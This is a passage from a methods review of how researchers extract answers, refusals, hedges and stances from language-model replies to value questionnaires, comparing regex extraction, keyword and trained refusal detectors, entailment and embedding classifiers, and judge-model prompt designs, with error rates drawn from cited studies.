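The coding instructions also favoured the rule, because they had coders look for much the same thing, a recognisable piece of an option. Coders had to label a reply [None] if it paraphrased an option without giving its number or wording. For example, one question asked whether the respondent was typically unable to get what they wanted out of life, and a model playing a "Ms. Nez" replied that she was "rarely, if ever, unable" to achieve her goals. Most readers would place that near "never or seldom", but the instructions required [None]. Stroligo and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders might do better in the comparison if coders accepted replies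 similar in meaning to an option.

Agree–disagree scales pose another problem because their options share words. The table below applies the rule, as the paper's main text describes it, to the example reply "I strongly agree", counting each word or number as a token.

| Option | Score without numbers | Score with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (1.) strongly disagree | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (2.) disagree | 0 | 0 |
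| (3.) agree | 1 | 1/2 |
| (4.) strongly agree | 1 | 2/3 |

If the options are unnumbered, the reply "I strongly agree" contains every token of both "agree" and "strongly agree". Both options score 1, so the rule finds a tie and records a clear answer as [None]. "I agree" scores 1 for "agree" and only 1/2 for "strongly agree", so the rule would keep mild agreement and discard strong agreement. It would discard "I strongly disagree" for the same reason. Numbering the options breaks the tie, even though the reply contains no number, because the reply contains one of the two tokens in "3. agree" and two of the three in "4. strongly agree".

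However, the paper's appendix describes the rule differently. There the program counts overlapping tokens instead of computing fractions, and extra checks exclude options that match only in part. "Strongly agree" then gets 2 points and "agree" gets 1, so the rule returns the right option. The extra checks are necessary. Without them, the reply "Some people agree and others disagree" would give 2 points to "neither agree nor disagree" and 1 each to "agree" and "disagree", so the program would record a hedge as the midpoint answer.

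The fractional version also gets one of the coders' own examples wrong. The questionnaire's fourth option is just "4." and its fifth is "5. very often". A reply of "4. very often" mixes the two, so the coders label it [None]. The rule returns option 4 instead, because "4." is a single token and scores 1, which is higher than the fifth option's score. Anyone who reuses the rule should run cases like these through the released code before using it on an attitude scale.

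Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking on opinion questions. They hand-labelled 2,070 replies from five models to 414 Pew Research Center survey questions on public issues. String matching labelled 55% of the test replies correctly. A 7-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned on labelled replies reached 99%, and 96% when trained on 80 examples.

Several differences could explain why the trained classifier did better this time. It was far larger than RoBERTa, and it was trained on real replies from the same models that produced the test replies, whereas the encoders were trained mostly on templates. The test replies came from models released in 2023, some of which often refused, and another study's string-matching rule may behave quite differently. The 55% is still an important warning for value questionnaires because it comes from opinion items, whereas the 0.96 comes from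 questions about a respondent's own life, which a model can answer in character without addressing a contested issue.

### When formatting changes the ranking of models

A rule that misses the same share of answers from every model distorts a comparison less than one that misses more from some models than from others. Error that differs between models is called differential error, and formatting habits can cause it. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, shows this effect in three other models on four factual tests: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. For each model, a human annotator checked 100 answers per test against the answer key, 1,200 in all.

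Every prompt instructed the model to finish with "the answer is X" so that regular expressions could find it. Regular expressions, or regexes, are search patterns that can each match many variants of a text. Three judge models also checked each answer against the key, and the study averaged their verdicts. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the four tests, calculated from each test's published results.

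| Model | Regex | Judge models | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.8 | 70.1 | 69.5 |

Gemma ranks last of the three models when the human grades the answers, but first when the regexes do. It followed the requested format more strictly, while the other models more often put their answers in bold, italics or a box that the patterns did not cover. Llama lost the most on the mathematics problems, where the regexes marked 57 of its 100 answers correct and the human marked 92 correct. The correlation with the human's verdicts, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and test, was 0.77 for the regexes and 0.99 for the judge models.

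These figures do not contradict Stroligo and colleagues, who compared their rule only with small encoders, not with a large judge model. The two rules also tend to make opposite errors. A regex that requires a set phrase errs mostly by missing answers, while a search for any matching token is more likely to find answers that are not there.

The judge models' near-perfect result is harder to transfer to value questions, because the judges had an answer key and only needed to decide whether two answers were equivalent. Opinions have no key, and a judge has to decide whether the reply takes a position at all. A missed answer on a factual test usually counts as wrong and lowers the score, but on a value questionnaire it leaves a gap, which can move the average either way depending on which positions are missing. The differential error does carry over, since a model that often uses bold type on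 a mathematics test may well use it on a survey.

### Avoiding the search

Researchers long avoided extraction by reading the model's probabilities instead of generating a reply and parsing it. First-token evaluation compares how likely each option letter, such as A, B or C, is to be the first token of the reply, and records the most likely one as the model's choice.

A chat model may be about to start its reply with something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal, in which case the comparison ranks letters that were all unlikely to come first. Wang and colleagues measured how often the letter chosen this way differed from the option in the written reply, using six models and the 414 opinion questions. The mismatch was as high as 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all of it. Telling the model to start with a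 single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

An example in the prompt could even create a preference. When the prompt showed a sample question with the answer "C", first-token evaluation selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the written replies were spread more evenly over the options. Without the sample, and with an instruction to start with a letter, C's share was 32.1%.

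The mismatch also affected knowledge tests, though less than opinion questions. On MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), altered the questions in various ways and found that written answers changed less than first-token choices. The two methods were about equally stable only for a Mistral model, whose first tokens matched its text.

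These models are all old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger Llama models, so the percentages are poor estimates for a current model. The problem remains wherever software considers only the permitted labels, as in the constrained decoding that Bernardelle and colleagues used. Stroligo and colleagues cite the mismatch as a reason to classify free text instead.

Structured output is a less drastic way to make extraction easier. The researcher prompts the model to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, and a program reads the field called "answer". QSTN, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, works this way. If a reply is not valid JSON, the package tries to repair it. If the repair fails, the package records a parsing error next to the original text, so the researcher can see which replies were lost.

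QSTN's JSON parser does not compare a field's contents with the item's options, so valid JSON containing "I'd rather not discuss this" passes without an error. The researcher still has to match the contents to an option and decide how to handle replies that match none. The package also lets a judge model sort free-text replies, and researchers can add a label for replies with no valid answer. If they don't, the judge's list of labels contains only the item's own options, none of which fits a hedge.

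## Detecting refusals and hedges with word lists and trained classifiers

Pattern extraction returns the same blank result whether a model refuses, hedges or states a middle position as its own view, so researchers need another tool to measure how often a model declines to answer. The usual tools come from safety research, which uses them to check whether a model refused a dangerous request. Most of the error rates below therefore describe replies to requests about toxins, crimes or hacking, and apply only partly to replies about taxes or abortion.

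### How a keyword refusal detector works

A keyword refusal detector takes only a few lines of code.

```
is_refusal(reply, phrases):
    text = reply in lower case, with curly apostrophes made straight
    for each phrase in phrases:
        if text contains the phrase: return YES
    return NO
```

Some word-list searches, like the one Röttger and colleagues used, check only the opening words of a reply. This can prevent false alarms, but it can also miss refusals that come later. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about situations involving nationality or mental illness, such as renting a room to someone from North Korea. Each model gave a rating and an explanation, and a program searched the 360 explanations for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able". It flagged 67, and a human coder confirmed 63 of them as refusals.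 All 54 explanations that opened with one of the phrases were refusals. In the other 13 the phrase came later, and 9 of those were refusals while 4 were substantive answers. Searching only the opening would have avoided the 4 false alarms but missed the 9 refusals.

Small differences in punctuation can also make a pattern miss refusals. In a second set of replies, about what action to take in cases such as housing assistance, Llama 3.1 wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe in 20 refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans. A pattern with a straight apostrophe missed all of them. With these refusals included, the model refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans. Without them, the ratio was only 1.15.

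The table below applies three rules to the five invented replies about taxing the rich. The short list contains "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I can't". The long list adds "as an AI", which appears in several published lists. The third rule flags any reply under 50 characters. Kashif and colleagues combined this rule with their phrases.

| Invented reply | Type | Short list | Long list | Under 50 characters |
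|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "3) Agree." | Answer | No | No | Yes |
| 2. "As an AI I have no personal opinions, but on balance I would disagree." | Hedged answer | No | Yes | No |
| 3. "As an AI I have no personal opinions. Supporters say one thing, critics another." | Hedge | No | Yes | No |
| 4. "I think it is a real toss-up and I would not pick a side." | Owned midpoint | No | No | No |
| 5. "I'd rather not discuss this." | Refusal | No | No | Yes |

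The short list flags none of the replies. The long list wrongly flags reply 2, which takes a position, and misses reply 5, the only outright refusal. Its flag on reply 3 is correct if the researcher is looking for all non-answers and wrong if only refusals count. The length rule catches reply 5 but also flags reply 1, which is a valid answer. Kashif and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the rule only to explanations, not bare ratings. In their data, the rule caught nothing that the phrases had missed.

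A false alarm tends to do more damage than a miss when the detector runs before pattern extraction. If the detector misses reply 5, the extraction rule still finds no option in it and returns NONE. If the detector flags reply 2, the program drops a reply that the extraction rule would have read correctly as "disagree". A researcher can avoid this by extracting options first and running the detector only on replies that yielded none. But the extraction rule sometimes finds an option in a hedge, and the detector then never runs on that reply.

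### Keyword detectors compared with human coders

The next two validations use refusals of harmful requests, so they are relevant only for what they show about the detectors. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, prompted 32 models to design toxic proteins. To choose a refusal detector, they sampled 200 replies across all the models, and two people labelled each as a refusal or compliance. The two agreed on 90.5% of the replies (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion. The keyword detector searched for any of 31 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", from a set of safety tests called HarmBench. It had a precision of 93.0%, a recall of 56.4% and a kappa of 0.54.

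These figures are enough to rebuild the confusion matrix. The coders found 94 refusals, and 56.4% of 94 is 53, which leaves 41 misses. With a precision of 93.0%, 53 correct flags imply 57 flags in total, so 4 were false alarms.

| | Keywords: refusal | Keywords: no refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: refusal | 53 | 41 | 94 |
| Coders: compliance | 4 | 102 | 106 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

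The detector classified 57 of the 200 replies as refusals (28.5%), while the coders classified 94 as refusals (47%). Researchers can correct the detector's figure if they know its error rates, but someone who sees only the 28.5% cannot tell that it is too low. According to Quan and colleagues, most of the 41 refusals the detector missed used indirect language that matched none of its phrases.

The size of the gap depends on how common refusals are. They were unusually common in this sample, compared with the average of about 20% across the 32 models that Quan and colleagues report. At that average, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would report a refusal rate of about 14%.

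Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, got a better result from phrase matching. They collected replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Three of the researchers labelled every reply. Phrase matching gave the same label as the researchers for 90.0% of replies (kappa 0.80), and the trained classifier WildGuard did so for 96.3% (kappa 0.93).

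The keyword detector in the toxin study agreed with its coders on only 77.5% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching in the study by Joad and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies treated disputed replies. Joad and colleagues calculated their figure on the 401 replies that all three coders labelled the same way, whereas Quan and colleagues kept the disputed ones. On the full set of XSTest replies, phrase matching agreed with the individual coders between 84.1% and 87.6% of the time. The toxin study also covered 32 models from many developers, and these models probably decline in more ways than a single list can cover. The requests also differed, and the phrase lists may have too. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

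A word list built for one model and one task can be nearly perfect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) asked Gemma 3 to complete sentences about gender, race, politics and religion, and detected failures with 13 phrases compiled after analysing 250 sample prompts. A hand audit of 504 replies found no false alarms and an average recall of 0.985. The list included unusual entries such as "provide the full prompt", because the model mostly evaded the task by asking for more text. Only 38 of the 1,743 replies that failed to complete the sentence were explicit policy refusals, so a generic list would have missed most of the failures. The list's accuracy may not carry over to value questions. A reply that opens with "As an AI" has almost certainly failed to complete a sentence, but it may still go on to answer a value question.

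Other word lists flag too many replies as refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on legitimate requests from a cyber defence competition, using a detector whose patterns included warnings such as "potentially harmful" and "could be misused for". The detector flagged 50% of 200 replies as refusals, while the majority of three coders labelled only 35% as refusals. They agreed on 80% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.60. These figures imply 65 correct flags, 35 false alarms, 5 missed refusals and 95 replies correctly left unflagged, which gives a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.93. The false alarms may well be replies in which the model helped with the task and added a warning, but the study does not break them down by pattern.

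The HarmBench phrases and the cyber defence patterns have similar kappas (0.54 and 0.60), but one detector understates the refusal rate by 18.5 percentage points and the other overstates it by 15, so a study that reports only kappa omits the direction of the error.

### Why the main error may reverse on value questions

On harmful requests, a stock phrase is usually a reliable sign of refusal. In the toxin study, only 4 of the 106 compliant replies contained any of the 31 phrases, even though "As an AI" was one of them. The main problem was missed refusals, which contained no stock phrase. On value questions, models often use a stock phrase and then say something substantive, so mistaking these replies for refusals would be the larger problem.

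The most direct evidence comes from the attitude study by Kashif and colleagues, in which 36 of the 297 explanations that were not refusals (12%) opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. The three phrases in the study's list did not match these disclaimers, but if the list had included "as an AI" and caught all 36, false alarms would have risen from 4 to as many as 40, and precision would have fallen from 0.94 to about 0.61. Misses were apparently rare. The researchers searched the unflagged explanations for other ways of refusing and found none, but they did not estimate recall on a random sample. With a list like HarmBench's, false alarms would therefore have been the main error.

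The longer list would also have wrongly discarded answers about Americans three times as often as answers about North Koreans, because the disclaimers appeared in 28 of 160 answers about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans. All three models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 3.1, produced 25 of the 36 disclaimers. Larger models may disclaim more or less often.

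In the older hand coding by Röttger and colleagues, 95 of 100 invalid replies disclaimed any opinion and 6 refused. As a rough illustration, suppose a detector with "as an AI" on its list flags all 95. Even if those include every refusal, its precision for refusals is 6 / 95, or about 0.06. Its precision for non-answers is much higher, because most of the flagged replies were hedges. But at least 17 of the 95 argued for one side only, and if those count as taking a position, precision for non-answers is at most 78 / 95, or about 0.82.

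The calculation shows that the same flags can be nearly useless for counting refusals but fairly good for counting non-answers. Its error rate can't be generalized to all value questionnaires, because the sample contains only replies that had already failed to choose a single option, all from models available in January 2024, and because a disclaimer need not contain the exact words "as an AI".

The reversal also depends on which phrases are on the list. Removing "as an AI" eliminates most of the false alarms, but the list then misses most hedges. Some hedges contain no disclaimer, and no short list covers all the ways of describing two sides without endorsing either. A researcher who wants to catch every non-answer could therefore still find that misses are the main error, particularly with a model that writes balanced essays without mentioning that it is an AI.

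The cyber defence study shows that false alarms also occur outside value questions. They become common whenever a model adds cautious phrases to replies that give the user what they asked for. This is likely with value questions because the model can disclaim having opinions and then give one.

One way to reduce both errors is to use keywords only for the clearest cases. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied replies to requests for harmful content about demographic groups. They took the most frequent replies from each model, checked by hand which were refusals, and used the wording of those refusals as their keyword list. The list covered about 72% of all replies. A language model then sorted the rest into compliance, refusal and "partial refusal", meaning a reply that complies but includes a disclaimer or ethical reservations.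 On 500 hand-labelled samples, the weighted F1 score averaged 92.5%.

On a value questionnaire, this kind of partial refusal would be a hedged answer. Kashif and colleagues also recommend a separate category for replies that disclaim and then answer, which lets a researcher keep the position in reply 2 and still report how often the model disclaims.

### Counting hedge words

A hedge word list contains expressions of uncertainty or attribution, such as "may", "perhaps" and "some argue". A program counts how often they occur in a reply, usually divides by the number of words, and labels the reply a hedge if the result exceeds a threshold. This measures how cautious the reply sounds, not whether it takes a position.

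| Invented reply | Hedge expressions | Takes a position |
|---|---|---|
| "Some argue that the rich pay too much, and that may perhaps be true of a few, but I disagree." | 3 | Yes |
| "Supporters call the top rate theft. Critics call it fairness. Both sides have evidence." | 0 | No |

A list of "may", "perhaps", "some argue" and "I think" performs equally poorly on the five original replies. Its only match is the "I think" in reply 4, which states a middle position as its own view and is not a hedge. Reply 3, the real hedge, scores zero because it attributes the arguments to "supporters" and "critics". Adding those two words would catch it, but would also raise the score of any reply that describes the supporters' case before rejecting it.

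A word like "may" can express uncertainty about something other than the model's position. In "Higher taxes may slow growth, so I oppose them", the model is unsure about the effect on growth but firmly opposes higher taxes. In "Employers may not discriminate", the word expresses permission rather than uncertainty.

Counting word-list matches can give badly misleading results. Kashif and colleagues applied HurtLex, a lexicon of hurtful language, to the refusals in their data. Every refusal matched, because HurtLex includes "can" and their program split "can't" into "can" and "t". Dividing the number of matches by the reply's length made the problem worse, because a single match gave a very short refusal a high score. With "can" removed, HurtLex flagged only 20.6% of the refusals to the attitude questions, but it still flagged between 85% and 90% of the replies that complied, because of subject-matter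 words like "disorder" and "political".

Lists of hedge words can have the same problems. A list that contains "can" or "could" would match many plain statements of ability. If the score is hedges per word, one "perhaps" in a five-word answer would score higher than several in a long essay. Some topics also call for more uncertain language than others, whatever the model's position.

To validate a hedge list, a researcher needs hand-labelled replies to value questions that include many hedged answers as well as hedges, because these two are the hardest to tell apart by counting words. Almost any list would look good on a sample of plain answers and long balanced essays. Without this check, the count is better reported as a measure of tone.

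### What trained refusal classifiers learn

A trained refusal classifier learns from replies labelled as refusal or compliance. It can learn to recognise refusals that share no phrase, which helps with the indirect refusals that keywords miss. Quan and colleagues also tested the SORRY-Bench judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that its developers fine-tuned on human judgements of refusals. It found 87 of the 94 refusals in the toxin sample, compared with 53 for the keywords, and its kappa was 0.80.

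The same classifier raised 13 false alarms, compared with 4 for the keywords. Its estimate of the refusal rate was close to the coders' (50% compared with 47%) because its 7 misses offset some of the false alarms.

What a classifier learns depends on its training examples. Some widely available examples come from research on harmful requests and have only two labels. The developers of WildGuard also built WildGuardMix, a dataset with both harmful and harmless prompts. Khorramrouz and Levy describe it as 87% synthetic, 11% real conversations between users and models, and 2% text written by annotators. In *Measuring What Matters*, a guide to testing the safety of chatbots, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) warn that open-source refusal classifiers learn from generic datasets and may not recognise how a particular application refuses. They suggest that developers may have to fine-tune their own.

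Two labels are also too few for value questions. A classifier that can only choose between refusal and compliance must group a balanced essay either with refusals such as reply 5 or with real answers.

The disputed XSTest replies give some idea of how a classifier handles such cases. WildGuard agreed with the coders on 96.3% of the undisputed replies, but on 89.5% of all 450 when Joad and colleagues used the majority label, so it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed replies. In one of these, a model asked about bed bugs wrote "I can't give you specific pest control advice as I'm an AI", then offered general information. WildGuard labelled this a refusal, while the coders were divided. Like a hedged answer, the reply is a disclaimer followed by content.

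Joad and colleagues regard these replies as ambiguous rather than as systematic classifier errors. Their figures give this view some support. One coder agreed with WildGuard on 94.9% of all replies but with each of the other two coders on only 89.7%, so at least one person classified the replies much as WildGuard did. Disagreement over about a tenth of the replies may be acceptable in a study of harmful requests. But the disputed kind of reply may be more common on a value questionnaire, and calling it a refusal removes a position from the data.

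These scores therefore do not provide an error rate for value questions. A researcher can instead fine-tune a classifier on replies to the questionnaire itself, with separate labels for each option, hedges and refusals. A small labelled set may be enough, since Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on 80 labelled replies to opinion questions. The classifier would need to be checked again before it is used on a new model that words its replies differently.

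## Labelling replies with judge models and stance classifiers

A refusal classifier detects only whether a model answered. To place an answer on a scale, a researcher needs a tool that also detects which side the reply takes and how strongly. Stance classifiers do this by choosing from a short list of labels, and judge models by following written instructions. Both can classify replies that never name an option, but how they classify a hedge depends largely on whether the researcher gave them a label for it.

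### Entailment classifiers without a neutral label

Researchers who have no labelled replies for training can reuse an entailment model, a classifier built to estimate whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. To classify stance, they write a short sentence for each label, such as "The author strongly agrees", and have the model estimate how well the reply supports each one. The softmax function rescales these estimates into confidences that add up to 1, and the reply gets the label with the highest confidence.

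In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) used the entailment model mDeBERTa to classify replies. They adopted a two-axis framework from Feng and colleagues (2023) and collected 4,030 replies to the Political Compass Test from 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Their prompt asked for a complete opinion on each statement, so the models could reply in prose. The classifier had four labels, one for each option of the test, and none for a neutral reply or a refusal.

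The score of a reply is the confidence of the winning label times a fixed weight:

- strongly agree: +10 × confidence
- agree: +5 × confidence
- disagree: −5 × confidence
- strongly disagree: −10 × confidence

A confidence of 0.86 in "strongly disagree" therefore gives −8.6. The next table uses invented confidences to show how the formula treats different replies.

| Reply | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Score |
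|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disagreement in plain words | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | −4.75 |
| Fierce disagreement in convoluted words | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −4.50 |
| Hedge that lists both sides | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | +1.45 |
| Reply that fits every label equally well | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |

The hedge is scored as agreement because all four labels fit it poorly and "agree" fits slightly better than the rest. The four confidences add up to 1, so the highest is at least 0.25, and every reply except an exact tie scores at least 1.25 points away from zero. The last row is a tie, and the formula scores all such ties as "disagree". An entailment model has an outcome for texts that neither support nor contradict each other, which would suit a hedge, but the usual conversion discards it and compares only the support for each label.

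The first two rows show why confidence is a poor measure of intensity. How easily the classifier can tell the labels apart depends on the wording as well as the strength of the opinion, so a mild view in plain words can score further from zero than a fierce one in difficult prose. Nadeem and colleagues convert the scores back into the test's four options, using a threshold to separate the strong options from the mild ones. If the threshold were 5, the fierce disagreement in the second row would count only as "disagree".

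This could distort comparisons between languages. If the classifier is less confident in Balochi than in English, the same firm opinion gets a weaker score in Balochi, and the model looks more moderate there. Nadeem and colleagues report that GPT models take libertarian-left positions in English and authoritarian-left ones in the Pakistani languages. They acknowledge that their classifier was trained mostly on translated English data, which may affect how it classifies disagreement or ambiguity in Urdu or Balochi. Some of the reported shift could therefore come from the classifier. Native speakers checked the translated statements with near-perfect agreement, but that check did not cover the labels on the replies.

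Adding up all four weighted confidences, instead of using only the winning label's, could partly fix the problem. The hedge in the table would then score −0.15, close to zero. But zero means a middle position, so the hedge would look like a reply that takes one. To exclude the hedge, the classifier needs a label for replies that take no position, or a minimum confidence below which it returns nothing. A confidence cut-off is not reliable, though, since the one Stroligo and colleagues used found no non-answers on their knowledge tests.

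### Matching by embedding similarity

Another way to avoid both training data and exact wording is to compare texts as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes one embedding for the reply (r) and one for each option (o), then picks the option with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity = (r · o) / (|r| × |o|)

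The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the denominator corrects for the lists' magnitudes. Unlike pattern extraction, this method could match "a real toss-up" to "neither agree nor disagree".

The main weakness of embedding similarity on value questions is that texts about the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they take opposite sides. A high similarity also does not mean a strong opinion. A hedge about taxing the rich may be almost as close to "agree" as to "disagree", but, as with entailment, it is still matched to one of the options unless the researcher sets a minimum similarity. If the item has a midpoint, the hedge may be grouped with replies that actually take the middle position.

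### The parts of a judge prompt

Researchers can use a judge model without labelled examples or a fixed set of labels, because they can describe the labels in ordinary language. One published design makes a single call to the judge, which returns either a stance or "refusal". Another uses a first call to decide whether the reply takes a position, and a second call to score only the replies that do.

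The one-step design comes from IssueBench (Röttger et al., 2026), a framework for measuring slant in writing assistance. Bruinsma and colleagues reused its labels in their Swedish election study, as did Chalkidis (2026) in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, a study of how prompt construction affects the political stance researchers measure. The two-step design comes from Timoneda.

| Part of the prompt | One step (Chalkidis) | Two steps, first call (Timoneda) | Two steps, second call (Timoneda) |
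|---|---|---|---|
| Input | User's message, reply, description of the topic and its two opposing positions | Reply only | Reply, with a phrase that names the topic |
| Labels | 1 to 5, or refusal | Takes a position, refuses, or asserts a default | Whole number from 0 to 10 |
| Basis for the label | How much of the reply goes to each side | Whether the reply presents a view as its own | Which position the reply takes |
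| Rule for hard cases | Disregard any slant in the user's request | A clear yes or no counts, even a reluctant one | Hedging counts only if it weakens the commitment |
| Output | JSON object with one field | One label in capitals | One number |

Restricting a judge's output makes it easy for a program to read, but the judge does not always follow the format. It may explain its choice first, or write "between 2 and 3". The researcher can then call the judge again, search the output for a label or record a failure. Searching the judge's output has all the same problems as extracting patterns from the model's replies. Assigning a default label is even riskier. In their 2024 experiments with open-ended texts, Röttger and colleagues counted any verdict other than agree or disagree as "neither", so a formatting error by the judge would have looked like a reply without a position. A separate code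 for unreadable output prevents this confusion.

### One step: how much of the reply goes to each side

The one-step scale is the Swedish study's stance scale, which runs from 1 for texts that present only the first position to 5 for texts that present only the second. The score depends on how much of the text goes to each side.

Chalkidis changed one number in these definitions, relaxing points 2 and 4 from IssueBench's "overwhelmingly" on one side (about 90%) to "substantially" (about 75%), so that replies 75% to 90% on one side would not end up at 3. The new wording still leaves a gap. A reply that gives 60% of its space to one side falls short of the 75% needed for a 2 or 4, but it is not really balanced either, and the instructions forbid a 3 when there is a clear tendency, so the judge has to break one of the two rules.

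The Swedish labels suggest that a strict definition can make points 2 and 4 narrow. Bruinsma and colleagues kept the word "overwhelmingly" and looked for issues on which at least half of a model's replies to neutral prompts had the same label. They found 367 such cases across the six models. The majority label was "neutral/ambivalent" in 193 of them, "only pro" in 169 and "mostly pro" in 5. The models may have written either balanced or one-sided texts, or the judge may have labelled many moderately slanted texts as neutral. Relabelling the texts with the 75% wording would show which explanation is right.

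### Two steps: whether there is a position, then where it lies

Timoneda's first call applies the ownership rule. Every reply it does not label a refusal goes to the second call, which uses a different scoring guide for each topic.

Under most of the guides, hedging moves the score toward 5 "only when it materially dilutes the commitment". A reply that says "reluctantly, yes" should therefore score much like one that says "yes". The rule does not quantify "materially", so the judge decides when caution becomes a weaker position. Timoneda narrows that choice on some topics. In the vaccine guide, mentioning rare side effects does not count as hedging, because it is part of the medical consensus. In the climate change guide, a reply that affirms human causation without mentioning severity still scores 7 or 8, because leaving out the severity does not count as playing the threat down.

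The second call has no label for refusals, so it cannot correct the first call's mistakes. If the first call passes a hedge as an answer, the second will probably score it 5. On Catalan independence, the guide describes 5 as presenting legitimate cases on both sides without a lean, which could fit a hedge as well as a middle position the model actually holds. If the first call instead labels a hedged answer a refusal, that error also stands, because the reply never gets a score.

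### The same replies under both designs

The next table applies both designs to the five invented replies about taxing the rich, plus two new ones. The one-step labels use the Chalkidis wording, with 1 for texts that present only the view that taxes are too high. The points follow Bruinsma and colleagues, who convert 1 to +2 and 5 to −2. Timoneda has no scoring guide for taxes, so the last column assumes one in which 0 means firm rejection of the statement, 1–2 disagreement, 3–4 leaning towards disagreement, 5 balance, 6–7 leaning towards agreement, 8–9 agreement and 10 firm agreement.

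| Invented reply | One step: label and point | Two steps: score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "3) Agree." | 1, so +2 | 8–9 |
| 2. "As an AI I have no personal opinions, but on balance I would disagree." | 4, so −1 | 1–4 |
| 3. "As an AI I have no personal opinions. Supporters say one thing, critics another." | 3, so 0 | None (refuses) |
| 4. "I think it is a real toss-up and I would not pick a side." | 3, so 0 | 5 |
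| 5. "I'd rather not discuss this." | Refusal | None (refuses) |
| 6. Three paragraphs for each side, then "Overall, I think they are taxed too highly." | 2 or 3, so +1 or 0 | 6–9 |
| 7. "I firmly disagree, although critics have a point about investment." | 4, so −1 | 0–2 |

Reply 3, the hedge, gets a 3 in the one-step design and counts as a 0 in the average. The two-step design leaves it out of the average. Replies 6 and 7 show that the designs also treat clear answers differently. The one-step judge weighs the six balanced paragraphs in reply 6 against a single sentence of opinion, while the two-step judge identifies the commitment at the end. Reply 7 loses a point in the one-step design for conceding something to the other side, so it gets the same label as the much weaker reply 2. In the two-step design, the concession has little or no effect on the label.

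The proportion of arguments is a sensible measure for an essay that a user will publish, but Chalkidis extended the one-step labels from writing tasks to requests for the model's opinion. When OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini received neutrally worded opinion questions generated by a language model, its average was within 0.02 of zero, on a scale that again runs from −2 to +2, for four of six topics, including immigration and the war in Gaza. Chalkidis describes the model as close to neutral. That is a fair description of the texts, but the same average could come from replies that call the issue balanced, replies that decline to take sides or opposing views that cancel out.

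The share of replies that drop out also differs greatly between the studies. Chalkidis excluded 5% of replies to template prompts and 2% of replies to generated ones as refusals. In Timoneda's study, both judges gave a stance score to 16,076 of 27,828 replies, which leaves 42% without a joint score. The tasks differ as well as the definitions, as in the comparison with the Swedish refusal rates, so the judge prompt's design explains only part of the gap.

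A side analysis by Timoneda left out the first call. Before the test question, scripted users made four statements about abortion, and the judges scored every reply to these statements from 0 to 10, with 5 for a reply that merely acknowledged the user's view. Claude's replies stayed at the midpoint through the first three statements. On the test question, with the first call in place, most of its replies counted as refusals. Without that call, the same reluctance to take sides looks like a centrist position rather than a refusal.

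### What the judge receives, and one-word replies

Judges that receive only the reply can misread very short ones. In the conversations about Nazism, Timoneda's scripted user finally demanded a straight answer, without caveats, on whether Nazism was evil. At that turn, 85% of the replies had five words or fewer, and most were just "Yes". Two judges scored the replies from 0 (defending Nazism or denying its crimes) to 10 (unambiguous condemnation). Often one judge gave a bare "Yes" a 5 and the other a 0, for an average of 2.5.

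Timoneda later corrected this with a fixed rule that scores a reply of five words or fewer as 10 if it begins with an affirmation such as "Yes" or "Evil", and as 0 if it begins with "No". The rule changed the scores of 75 replies from Grok and 99 from Gemma. After the correction, the two systems no longer seemed to soften their condemnation under pressure, and Gemma no longer seemed to treat a Nazi sympathiser differently from a neutral user.

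The judges had much less trouble with pizza, although 78% of the replies at the same turn were equally short. Even before the correction, they labelled a bare "Yes" as approval of pineapple, and the correction moved none of the estimated effects by more than 0.2. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. The pizza guide describes the reply as being about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which gives "Yes" a clear meaning, while the Nazism guide describes it only as an answer about Nazism. This explanation is untested, and the topics differ in other ways too, but restating the question adds only a few words to the prompt.

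Showing the judges the user's full message is riskier than showing them only the question. Chalkidis gives them both the message and the reply, with instructions to disregard any slant in the message, but they may not always do so. On climate change, GPT 5.4 mini's replies to neutral requests for information averaged −1.63 with template prompts and −0.39 with generated ones, where negative values mean a lean towards urgent action. Chalkidis attributes most of this gap to the templates, whose wording the model seems to treat as a leading question. But the judges read the same wording, so it could also have affected their labels. Relabelling the replies with only the topic and the two positions as context would separate the two effects.

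### Small changes to the instructions

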